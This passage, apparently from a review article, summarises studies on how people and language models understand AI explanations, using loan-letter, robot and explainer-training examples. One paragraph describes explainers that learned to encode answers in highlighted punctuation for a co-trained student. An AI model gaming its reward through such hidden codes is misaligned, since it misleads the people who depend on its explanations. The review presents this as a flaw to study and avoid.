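| Low, short | 40% | approve | approve → approve | approve → refuse |
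| Low, long | 40% | approve | approve → approve | approve → approve |
| Correct overall | | | 90% → 100% | 90% → 60% |

The same true sentence improves the officer's predictions by 10 points and worsens the applicant's by 30.

### Reading a score as advice

Lay readers often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network on home-equity credit data and presented it as a model that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. They interviewed nine people who had no machine learning training, and four thought a feature's negative score showed how changing the feature would affect the result. One reasoned that the values must be too low and should go up. But a negative score means only that the current value counted against the applicant, so raising that value could help or hurt.

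The researchers then gave 316 people a ten-question test online. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only feature scores got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but 28.7% of the others.

More explanations didn't reliably help. When the interviewees saw three kinds side by side, some took the new ones as confirmation of their mistake. A chatbot that told people why a question couldn't be answered from the scores raised accuracy on such questions from 28.7% to 49.7%. A version that also showed them an explanation they could answer it from raised accuracy to 65.7%. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. People who had used the second version may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, but they also did better on the answerable questions (80.4%), so they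 had probably learned to recognize which questions the scores could answer.

Asking applicants whether a letter is clear wouldn't reveal such misreadings. The chatbots didn't significantly change how understandable people found the explanations. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), even found that people were more likely to read too much into explanations they understood well.

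### People and language models as readers

Researchers often use language models as simulators because they cost less than human participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both human and language-model readers on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, and readers had to predict its answer to a follow-up question in which the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

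That follow-up reverses an assumption in the original question. Other follow-ups replace a key word with a synonym or broader term, change a quantity, such as "all" to "some", or add a relevant fact. Three language models also wrote their own follow-ups, making seven sets in total.

The human readers were 28 student volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups based on 50 questions. The table gives averages over the seven sets, first without an explanation and then with one. The figures for the two language models cover only GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, while the figures for people also include justifications GPT-4 wrote after answering.

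| Reader | Made a guess | Correct when guessing | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% → 85% | 84% → 86% | 44% → 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 81% | 84% → 86% | 54% → 70% |
| People | 100% → 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |

The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but people had to choose. Most of the models' apparent gains came from guessing more often. Scoring each declined question as a coin toss would reduce the gains to about 13 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.1. Both are still larger than the 2-point gain for people, which is about 14 more correct answers out of 700 and could easily be chance. People also saw each question a second time when they got the explanation, and the second look may have helped.

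Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both kinds of reader, but their evidence that explanations help people is weak. People's confidence did clearly rise, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations were persuasive but misleading. For example, after reading that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, one participant switched from a correct prediction of GPT-4's answer about police officers to a wrong one.

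The language models were also poor substitutes for these readers. GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, agreed with people only 57% of the time in both conditions. Two readers guessing at random would agree about half the time. An explanation that helps GPT-4.1 may therefore do little for a student, let alone a loan applicant.

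### Readers with and without AI training

Training in AI changes what people value in an explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. Both groups watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

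The numbers were the robots' estimates of the future reward from each possible move, and all three robots chose the move with the highest estimate. The numbers were therefore the only explanation taken directly from the decision process, though they didn't show why one move had a higher estimate than another. The plain-English reasons came from a separate system that imitates how a person might explain the same move. Both groups generally preferred these reasons, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people judge explanations by plausibility.

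The groups disagreed about the other two robots. Across five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, people without AI training had twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves. The AI students had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that displayed numbers. They found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent.

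Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. Many students assumed the numbers came from an algorithm they could work out and debug. Some people without AI training thought the robot must be intelligent *because* they couldn't understand it. The study measured impressions, so it can't show which group would have predicted the robots' moves better. The groups also came from different sources, although they were similar in age and education.

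Recent studies add little evidence about how much expertise affects understanding. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compared 10 novices with 10 experts on usability and satisfaction, too few people to detect any but large differences. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) had a language model adapt explanations of task plans to different readers, then asked participants whom each explanation was for. In a farming example, they recognized 90% of the explanations for AI experts but 23% of those for non-experts. In a construction example, the figures were 44% and 37%. The low figures for non-experts suggest that the model often failed to write noticeably differently for them, though recognizing whom an explanation is for doesn't show that it helps that reader.

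Expertise can also vary from one question to the next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time did best with arguments for and against the answer. Those who couldn't solve it did better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. Labeling each person simply as an "expert" or "non-expert" would hide this difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that most studies recruit non-experts and few fully describe what their participants know, which may be why their results conflict.

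### Training an explainer to teach a student

An explainer can also learn from how well its reader does. In Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, the reader is a student model that learns to imitate the prediction model. The method repeats three steps while *f* stays frozen:

1. The student learns to match *f*'s predictions on some examples. It also learns to produce explanations like the explainer's, by minimizing prediction loss + β × explanation loss, where β sets how much the explanations count.
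2. The student predicts *f*'s outputs on other examples, without seeing any explanations.
3. The method adjusts the explainer in the direction that would have made the predictions in step 2 more accurate.

The last step requires the gradient of the student's final error with respect to the explainer, computed by backpropagating through the student's training. To limit the computation, the method backpropagates through only one training step at a time.

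The explainer is simple. The prediction model for movie reviews has 48 attention heads, each weighting the words differently, and the explainer learns how much each head should count. The table gives the percentage of new examples on which the student matched *f*, for different numbers of training examples.

| What the student learned from | Reviews, 500 | Reviews, 2,000 | Photographs, 2,250 | Photographs, 9,000 |
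|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| Plus Integrated Gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Plus the average of all heads | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 |
| Plus the learned explainer | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 |

On reviews, a student model trained on 500 examples with learned explanations did better than one trained on 2,000 examples without explanations. On photographs, the advantage of learned explanations over averaging the attention heads almost disappeared as the number of examples grew. The comparison with Integrated Gradients isn't entirely fair, because the student produced its own explanations from attention and so could probably copy attention-based ones more easily. The methods might have ranked differently with a different student.

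Although the explainer had trained only with a machine, its explanations also looked more natural to people. They matched the words that people had marked as evidence in reviews better than the average of all heads did (0.73 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). Three volunteers ranked them closest to how they would explain the labels of photographs themselves. Neither test measured whether the explanations helped people predict *f*.

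Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the student received the explanation as part of its input. Some explainers learned to encode the answer by highlighting only punctuation or common words. Withholding explanations in step 2 removes the benefit of such a code, because the student can't use it on new examples.

More recent methods, including those of Hase and Potts and of Pres and colleagues, reward a language model when its explanation helps a simulator. The simulator can already interpret ordinary language, so it doesn't have to learn from the explainer. But its own answers can still affect the training. For ordinary questions, Hase and Potts kept only counterfactuals where the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so a simulator with different answers would have led to a different training set.

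### Helping one reader at another's expense

There is a simple argument that an explainer trained for one simulator may fail another:

1. The reward depends on whether a particular simulator predicts *f* correctly.
2. The simulator's prediction depends on what it already believes as well as on the explanation.
3. Training therefore favors explanations that supply what this simulator is missing, and gives no credit for stating what it already knows.
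4. Another reader may need the part that was left out, or may understand the same words differently.

In the loan example, an explainer trained with the officer as its simulator could learn to mention only how long the applicant has held their job. It would get a perfect score for letters that mislead applicants.

The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often. Language models and people share a lot of background knowledge, so an explanation that helps one reader will often help others. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ordinary self-explanations helped all five simulators on average, though by different amounts.

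The punctuation code is the clearest example of the problem because it helps only the student that learned it. Such a code should be less of a risk when the simulator doesn't train alongside the explainer. Researchers could test the argument directly by training an explainer with one simulator, then measuring how much its explanations help other simulators and people with different backgrounds.

Until there is better evidence, a lender could train with several simulators that hold different beliefs and base the explainer's reward on the one that gains least. In the loan example, this would favor a letter that gives both conditions, high debts and less than ten years in the job, so that both the officer and the applicant could predict every decision correctly. Codella and colleagues' method also lets the lender write the reasons in applicants' own vocabulary, but a letter in familiar words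 can still leave out a condition. The lender would still have to test the letters on real applicants, and again when a new group starts to apply, because the simulators may not share that group's beliefs.
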